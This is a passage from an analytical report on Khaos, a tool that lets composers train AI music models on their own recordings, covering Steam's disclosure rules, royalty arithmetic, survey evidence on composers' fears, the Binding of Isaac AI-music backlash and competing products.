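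Valve revised Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026 to clarify that it does not focus on tools that only make developers more efficient, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Developers must still disclose AI-generated content that players see or hear, and GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes wording that includes sound. A cue that a composer generates with Khaos and finishes herself would therefore probably need disclosure, even if copyright law treats it as her work.

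For music, the most likely illegal content is a copy of someone else's work. As guardrails, a studio could describe a model trained on cleared tracks, a search for copied melodies and a recorded cue to fall back on. Khaos's consent forms would support the claim about cleared tracks, but they would not cover the training data of any base model. Valve does not specify how well a guardrail must work. Players can report illegal AI content through the Steam Overlay, the menu that opens over a game, and a game with inadequate safeguards risks removal, according to tbreak's *Steam updates AI disclosure policy*.

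Once Valve approves a game for release, the developer must contact Steam Support to change the survey. A studio that adds live music in a later update should therefore expect to explain the change and tell Valve how to test it. According to a community analysis reported in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026), nearly half of the games released that October carried an AI disclosure. Approvals have become slower, and Dent (2026) reports in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* that Valve changed its rules in November to deal with a backlog that included many games made with AI.

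### Counting and paying for music on an offline machine

Khaos's promise to log every output and pay for each use is much easier to keep on a server than on a player's computer, which may stay offline for weeks. The game would have to store its own log and send it later. A player could delete the log first, and a pirated copy might never send one.

The log could be small. Magenta RealTime 2 produces 25 frames a second, each with 12 codes of 10 bits, so the complete sequence of codes takes up about 1.35 MB per hour. Anyone with the matching codec could rebuild the music from it. However, a detailed log tied to a player's account would show when and how that person plays, so the studio would have to handle it under data protection law.

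Watermarking is easier here than in the Listening Space. One code per composer's model would be enough to show that music in an online video came from that model, and a small embedder could add the code during play. The detector would still have to find the code beneath gunfire and dialogue, after a video site had compressed the sound. Players who modify games could also remove the embedder.

Charging by the hour would make little sense for most studios. If a game sells 100,000 copies and each buyer plays for 20 hours, a rate of 1p per hour of generated music would cost the studio £20,000. If each buyer plays for 100 hours, the bill rises to £100,000 with no extra sales. A fee of 20p per copy would also raise £20,000, of which Khaos would take at most £2,000. The studio could calculate that fee from sales figures, without collecting data from players' machines.

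Valve suggests covering the per-request charges of a live AI service with a higher game price, small in-game purchases, a subscription or a one-off add-on. A model running on the player's machine has no per-request server cost, so including its licence in the price of the game seems simplest.

Dividing the £18,000 among the people behind the source tracks is harder. Estimating the influences on two million hours of music would cost too much. Khaos could analyse logs from a few thousand players who agreed to share them and apply the results to all sales, although those players might not be typical. Paying each collaborator a flat percentage would remove the need for logs.

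The composer might worry more about the model than the payments. Every copy of the game must contain the model's weights to generate music offline, and encryption would only slow down someone determined to extract them. If her violinist later withdrew consent, the composer could retrain the model and the studio could issue an update, but players who never went online would keep the old model.

Running the model on a server would avoid these problems, but the studio would have to pay for computing for as long as people played the game, and the game would need a recorded score for anyone without a connection. PRS for Music might also have a claim on music streamed to players, though probably not on music that a player's own computer generates at home.

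## Demand from composers and studios, and competing products

Green's pitch to composers is based on his belief that generic AI music is taking low-budget jobs from them, and that they could keep some of those jobs by selling cheaper music from their own models. Boucher gives no figures for either claim. Other evidence clearly shows that composers are worried, but the evidence that they are losing money is weaker.

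### Are composers losing work?

PRS for Music surveyed more than 2,630 of its members about AI. MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned* dates the interviews to September 2025. Moore's *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points since 2023, and that 76% agreed AI could harm creators' livelihoods.

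A composer could agree with both statements without having lost any commissions. The respondents also make up only about 1.4% of PRS's 190,000 members, and worried members may have been more likely to reply. PRS published the results while it was lobbying ministers for stronger copyright protection. A separate study by ISM, a British musicians' association, also measured opinion. It found that 73% of musicians saw a threat from unregulated generative AI, according to Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026).

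*Brave New World?*, a report by Rachel Drury, comes closer to measuring lost income. According to Valerie Vaz MP, it brings together evidence from more than 10,000 British creators in music, writing, photography, art and performance, who described lost work and falling income. The headline findings group composers with illustrators and novelists, whose markets are quite different. The report also says that 99% of creators believe AI companies have scraped their work. Hardly any of them could check this, so the figure mostly reflects their distrust of AI companies.

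PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents to a survey by the Association of Photographers said they had lost work to generative AI. About 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied. Their income rose 10% over the year, although commissions fell. They may have charged more for the jobs they kept, or the photographers who had done worst may have left the association before the survey. Similarly, many composers could be losing jobs while the average income of those still working rises.

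### What has happened since CISAC's forecast

The best-known forecast, a 2024 study by CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy, put nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion, according to a press release from the streaming service Deezer (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The study assumes that regulation stays the same, in which case creators lose money because AI companies use their work without paying and because AI output replaces some of what they sell.

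Roberto Neri, chief executive of the Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters and composers, applied the forecast to composers for screen and games. Record of the Day's *Impact of Gen AI on the music industry* quotes him saying that "songwriters and media composers" could lose nearly a quarter of their income by 2028. That average may not fit all of them. In the same study, the share at risk was 56% for dubbing and subtitle translators but only 15% to 20% for screenwriters and directors, according to GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*.

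Royalties have kept growing so far. CISAC's member societies collected about €15.5 billion in 2025, up 11.3% from 2024, as Schlinger (2026) reports in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*. About 52% of that increase came from the Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American body whose figures CISAC counted for the first time. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4%, compared with 6.6% for 2024 in CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025).

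Music royalties from television and radio fell by about 3% in 2025, to €3.31 billion, after rising in 2024. Screen composers often rely on these royalties. AI may not have caused the decline, since audiences have been moving from broadcasting to streaming for years, and Schlinger reports that digital income rose sharply.

The forecast could still be right despite these figures, because it runs to 2028 and royalties can grow while remaining lower than they would have been without AI. The figures also capture almost none of AI's effect on game music, because studios normally pay composers a commission fee directly. If a studio uses Suno instead, the composer loses £1,000, but no collecting society's accounts change.

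### Plenty of AI music, few listeners

Deezer has the best public data on how much AI music people upload and play. In October 2026, Wendel reported that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. A year earlier, the figure was just over 50,000 a day, according to Deezer (2025).

AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are fraudulent, genuine plays of fully AI-generated music make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

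Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gave the same range of 1% to 3% in April, when uploads were almost 75,000 a day. The share of listening could have tripled without leaving that range. Deezer also keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their small audience partly reflects its own policy. It sells its detection technology to other companies, which gives it a reason to emphasise how many AI tracks are uploaded.

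The small audience is reassuring for songwriters who live on streaming royalties, but much less so for game composers, because one producer at the studio, not the players, chooses a game's soundtrack. If she picks an AI track, everyone who plays the game hears it.

Listeners may not notice the difference either. Deezer commissioned Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025, and 97% could not tell AI music from human music in a test with two AI songs and one by humans. The test used songs, not battle cues, but it suggests a composer can't count on sounding obviously better than Suno.

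### Would a cheaper tier win work or undercut it?

Suppose a composer writes 20 cues a year at £1,000 each, and her clients replace six of them with generic AI music. Her income falls from £20,000 to £14,000. She then starts using her own model to generate cues, which she finishes herself and sells for £200 each.

If all six lost jobs come back at the lower price, she earns another £1,200. But each client who would have paid £1,000 and now chooses the £200 version costs her £800. Two such clients are enough to wipe out the gain. In general, the cheaper tier raises her income only if

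W × p > S × (P − p),

where W is the number of jobs she wins back, S is the number of existing clients who switch, P is her normal price and p is the lower one. At £200 she needs to win back more than four jobs for each client who switches. At £500 she needs only slightly more than one, but a studio that was happy with Suno is much less likely to pay £500.

This leaves out her time, which is the best argument for Green's idea. Suppose a full commission takes four days and a cue from the model takes half a day. She earns £250 a day from commissions and £400 a day from cues, so she would earn more when clients switched if she could fill her week with £200 cues. But she would need eight cues to fill the four days that one commission used to take, and Green is pitching the tool to composers who don't have enough work.

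The risk of undercutting depends a lot on what she sells. Green's examples, such as a longer cue or one without the piano, are all variations on existing music. If she offers the lower price only for variations on a cue the client has already licensed at full price, nobody can use the cheaper tier to avoid the original commission. She might also earn money from changes she used to make for free.

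The contracts described earlier limit that version of the idea. If the studio bought all the rights to the cue, she can't put it in the Workshop unless she gets them back, while the studio can extend the cue with any tool. The safest product for her to sell is therefore a variation on music she licensed while keeping her rights, but that arrangement is less common in games.

She could also design the two tiers for different clients. A studio that wants an exclusive main theme, with a promise that she owns every note, would still have to commission it. For music that comes mostly from the model, she would promise less about ownership and could license the same piece to several clients. Those terms would be fine for the background music in a shop menu but would put off a studio that plans to release a soundtrack album.

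Her competitors can do the same, which is the harder problem. The first composer to offer £200 cues might win a fair amount of work. If all 200 composers on the early-access list offer them, studios can compare prices and may soon consider £200 expensive. Some clients will also remember the low price when they negotiate the next full commission.

A studio that only needs a cheerful loop has little reason to buy it from a composer, since a generic service will make one for almost nothing. She has a better chance with clients who already know her music, need new cues to match it, or have lawyers who won't accept Suno. A cheaper tier is probably worth trying for a composer who has already lost her low-budget clients, because she has little work left for it to undercut. A composer who still earns most of her living from mid-priced commissions risks more than Green's pitch suggests, because the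 cheaper tier could undercut those commissions.

### Composers who welcome these tools

Some musicians are enthusiastic about models trained on their own work. Mr. Bill, a Sydney producer, contributed music to an AI instrument made by the British company DataMind Audio. In Making Scene's *DataMind Audio Unveils Virtual AI Instrument*, he calls it a chance to share his style "without sacrificing my identity" and looks forward to hearing what other people make with it. He is a paid partner speaking in the company's publicity, so he is hardly neutral. Still, electronic producers have long sold sounds and samples for other people to use, so a model is a natural next product for them.

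Ilya Tolchenov, a composer who co-founded the London company Delphos, says that musicians can train a model on their own style and then write faster with it, which he compares to "collaborating with yourself on your best day" in Music Week's *AI-based Delphos launches as music generator for creators*. This could help a composer who needs to write three hours of exploration music for a game on a tight deadline, since she could keep the model's good ideas and spend her time on the scenes that players will remember.

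PRS also accepts that composers use AI. When it published the survey, its chief strategy officer, John Mottram, said creators were already using AI "to find new ways to enhance their creativity". He objected instead to companies that train AI on music without permission or payment.

Cody Matthew Johnson, who composed the music for *The Division 2: Echoes of Central Park*, thinks AI is most valuable to creativity as an assistive technology, because it can make music more accessible and give more people a way to express themselves. He objects to it as a substitute for human creativity (Williams and Dwiar, 2026, *The Division 2 Echoes of Central Park composer shares his stance*).

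On that view, Khaos's Workshop looks much better than its Listening Space. A composer who generates sketches in the Workshop and finishes them herself is using an assistive tool. But when a client buys a cue straight from the Listening Space, without her doing any work on it, the client has replaced her, even though she agreed to it and gets paid.

### The AI songs in The Binding of Isaac

Players can punish a studio for using AI music, as the developer Nicalis found in November 2026. Nicalis updated *The Binding of Isaac: Repentance+*, an expansion of a popular dungeon game, with a secret run that parodied *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which came out the same day. A Reddit user found 14 pieces of AI-generated music for the run in the game's files. *Nicalis Removed AI Music from The Binding of Isaac* (Serebrennikova, 2026) reports that there were seven full songs, plus intros and outros, and that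 some files still carried metadata from Suno. The game had no AI disclosure.

Edmund McMillen, the game's creator, said he "had no idea" the run featured generated music. Nicalis soon removed the files from the PC version and sent the same fix to the console makers for approval. According to GamesRadar+'s *The Binding of Isaac removes AI-generated music from new update*, nobody had explained how the songs got in.

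By then, only 8% of recent Steam reviews of the expansion were positive. The base game has a separate page, where the daily counts in 2game.info's *The Binding of IsaacにAI生成の音楽* (2026) show how quickly opinion changed:

| Date in November 2026 | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 163 | 7 |
| 19 (the update) | 292 | 33 |
| 20 (the Reddit post) | 273 | 294 |
| 21 | 273 | 210 |
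| 22 (part of the day) | 131 | 139 |

Negative reviews rose almost ninefold on the day of the Reddit post, while positive ones hardly changed. The music was probably the main reason, but the update also had bugs, and one of the negative reviews that GamesRadar+ quotes is only about those. 2game.info counted the reviews without sorting them by complaint. Reviews also don't measure sales, since a fan who spends freely may leave an angry review of a game he has already bought and will keep playing.

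One reviewer was angry that Nicalis had hidden the AI music, and called undisclosed AI content "a spit in the face" to customers and to the artists who had worked on the game. His review doesn't mention Suno's training data.

If the songs had come from a consenting composer's model, through a product like Khaos, Nicalis would still have needed to disclose them under Steam's rules, and this reviewer would probably still have been annoyed if it hadn't disclosed them. A log of each output could have helped McMillen, who apparently didn't know what was in his game. But somebody at Nicalis would have had to show him the log, and an employee willing to add Suno songs without telling anyone might not use Khaos.

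### Studios that refuse AI and studios that want it

GamesRadar+ also mentions similar backlashes against *Big Walk*, whose developers admitted using generative AI and worried that they were part of the problem, and against *Stellar Blade: Blood Rain*.

Many game developers themselves dislike generative AI. Wood (2026) gathered the views of more than 30 of them for *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*. Their credits include *Dispatch*, *Marvel Rivals* and *Dragon Age*. Their views can explain why people refuse to use AI, but a journalist chose this small group, so it can't be used to estimate how common refusal is across the industry.

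Studios' releases suggest that reluctance to use AI is far from universal. Nearly half of the new games on Steam in October 2026 carried an AI disclosure, according to the count mentioned earlier. Those disclosures cover artwork, text and voices as well as music, so the share with AI music must be smaller. Still, many developers have decided that the savings are worth the risk of bad reviews. Most new Steam games also sell very few copies, and their developers may worry more about running out of money than about upsetting fans.

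Tim Willits, chief creative officer of Saber Interactive, says the studio keeps generative AI out of its licensed games but is experimenting with it in the game *Rideshare "Stimulator"*, according to GamingBolt's *Saber Interactive is Not Using Generative AI for Licensed Games, Says CCO*. Saber's chief executive has gone further, saying he would happily replace a writer with AI, according to GamesRadar+'s *"The Half-Life 2 of AI" will change people's minds about AI*.

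A company that makes a game based on somebody else's film or toy usually needs the owner's approval of its contents, and the owner's lawyers are likely to ask where the music came from. Signed consents and a list of source tracks would help answer that question. Saber can take more risks on its own games, so Khaos has to compete with Suno for those mostly on price and quality.

### Which objections can consent answer?

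Khaos offers a good answer to people who object to training on music without permission, provided the Workshop doesn't rely on a base model trained that way. Many people seem to object. In the Ipsos survey reported by Deezer, 73% of respondents thought AI companies were wrong to generate music from copyrighted work without the artist's clear agreement. The survey asked the public about music in general, and people often tell pollsters they care about ethics and then buy the cheaper product. But the PRS survey found even stronger support among composers. More than nine in ten wanted to decide whether AI tools could train on their music.

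Composers' consent does less to satisfy someone who thinks a game deserves music written for it. Petri Alanko, who composed the music for *Control Resonant* and has worked with its developer, Remedy, since 2004, told studios to avoid AI music if they respect their games and fans. The interview (Williams and Dwiar, 2026) is headlined *'Please, no library or AI music. Love your game, love your handiwork'*.

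Alanko mentions library music, whose composers have agreed to its use and get paid, and whose paperwork is normally in order. If Alanko objects to it anyway, he wants studios to care enough about the soundtrack to hire someone to write it, and clean paperwork doesn't meet that demand.

Khaos could reply that many studios can't afford Alanko. A small team with £500 for music has to choose between a library track, a Suno track and something cheap from a composer whose style suits the game. The third option is probably the closest to what Alanko wants, especially if the composer plays the game and finishes the music herself. A cue that the team orders from the Listening Space without speaking to her is much closer to a library track.

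Session musicians have another reason to object. A composer who uses her model to produce a new string cue doesn't need to book a violinist. The violinist who agreed to the training gets a share of the sale, which might be a few pounds, but loses a session fee that could easily have been over £100. She would need dozens of sales to make up for one session. She could reasonably sign this composer's consent form and still oppose AI music in general, because if she refuses, someone else's violin recordings will replace her anyway.

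Some players reject AI-generated content of any kind. A label saying "made with a model the composer owns" may persuade some of them, but it also reveals AI music they might never have noticed. In the Ipsos survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 45% of people who stream music wanted to filter it out, according to Wendel. Deezer reported that 69% of respondents wanted payouts for fully AI-generated music to be lower than for music made by people. Studios that read these figures may ask for a discount and not disclose where the music came from.

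Consent and a record of sources answer most of the legal objections and an important part of the ethical ones. They are most valuable to a studio that has already decided to use AI and wants to do so ethically. A studio that has promised its players not to use generative AI can't buy from Khaos without breaking that promise.

### Earlier products built on one artist's music

Several companies and artists have tried to sell or share a model of one musician. Most of the earlier models change how music sounds but don't compose it. In 2021, the American musician Holly Herndon released Holly+, which converted visitors' uploaded recordings into ones sung by a version of her voice. Voice-Swap converts a vocal into the voice of one of its partner singers. Its chief executive is the producer DJ Fresh, who has also worked at Stability AI, according to Voice-Swap's *Meet Our Team*.

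DataMind Audio's instrument, the Combobulator, takes a similar approach. Each of its models, called Artist Brains, is trained on one musician's recordings. A producer loads a Brain into ordinary music software and plays with the sound in real time. The product came out of a meeting at a hacker convention in 2022 that included Carr and Zukowski of Dadabots, who trained models on single albums.

These products pose little risk to a composer's normal income. The customer is another musician who still has to write the music, so selling them a Brain doesn't stop a games studio from commissioning a score. Khaos wants to sell finished cues to the studios, which is a bigger market but also the one where composers earn their living.

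Delphos is the closest match to Khaos. A musician loads separate recordings of her instruments into a model called a Soundworld, which learns her style and generates new music. She can use it herself or let others use it for a fee. Delphos promised from the start that musicians would keep control of their copyrights, and its director of music, Angus Moncrieff, is a film and television composer. The product already covers most of Khaos's basic idea, apart from training on the composer's own machine and tracing each output.

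Under the fourth option in the table, a composer pays no platform fees because she trains an adapter at home with Fragmenta, the open-source app described earlier, and finds her own clients.

| | Khaos | Delphos | DataMind Audio | Adapter made with Fragmenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The composer, and Khaos too if it hosts the model | Probably Delphos | DataMind Audio, and probably each customer | The composer |
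| Where does the model run? | Training on her computer; client requests undecided or undisclosed | On a hosted platform | On the customer's computer | On her computer |
| What trained the base? | Undisclosed, if there is one | Music Week mentions only the musician's own recordings | The launch announcement mentions only the artists' music | Licensed and Creative Commons recordings |
| Who may use it? | Fans and clients, within her limits | The musician, and others for a fee | Producers who buy it | Anyone she chooses |
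| What does the artist receive? | At least 90% of revenue | Income when others use the model; rate not reported | 50% of profits | Whatever clients pay her |
| Is it operating? | Training tool in early access; no date for client sales | A review site lists prices | Launched commercially; current status unconfirmed | Yes |

Half of the profits is a much smaller share than it sounds beside 90% of revenue, because costs are deducted first. If customers pay £100 for an Artist Brain and it costs DataMind Audio £60 to make and sell it, the profit is £40 and the musician gets £20. However, Making a Scene describes specialist engineers who tune each model for the artist, whereas a composer using Khaos has to prepare the tracks, train the model and diagnose any problems with its output herself.

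DataMind Audio runs the model on the customer's machine, so each customer presumably has a copy of the weights. Khaos's ban on reselling models would be hard to enforce if customers had their own copies. Delphos's customers never need the weights, but the musician has to trust the company with them.

Prices at Delphos suggest how much demand a composer might need. The AI Musicpreneur's *Delphos*, a review on a site that recommends AI music tools, lists credits at 1p each, with a minimum purchase of 50p. Customers would have to spend 100,000 credits on one composer's model to bring in £1,000, before Delphos took its share. The review doesn't give the number of credits a finished track requires. Neither it nor Music Week reports what any musician has earned from a Soundworld, a figure a composer would want before spending weeks clearing her tracks for Khaos.

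The large services can also imitate part of what Khaos offers. Suno already has the customers and a model that makes complete songs, so a composer might get better results by uploading her recordings there than by using a small model at home. But she would be giving Suno the permanent licence described earlier. Khaos's promise to leave her recordings alone is an advantage, though a composer on a tight deadline may care more about how the music sounds.

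Studios can also have music adapt to the player without generating any of it. *Tyger and UMG bring adaptive human-made music to video games* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that Universal Music Group licensed its catalogue in October 2026 to Tyger, which uses AI to choose human-made music for games. Players who object to generated music have less reason to object to this, because people wrote and performed everything they hear. The tracks weren't written for the game, so Alanko would presumably dislike them for the same reason he dislikes library music. But a studio that has just seen what happened to *The Binding of Isaac* may find it easier to choose a human band's recording than a cue from even the most carefully licensed model.
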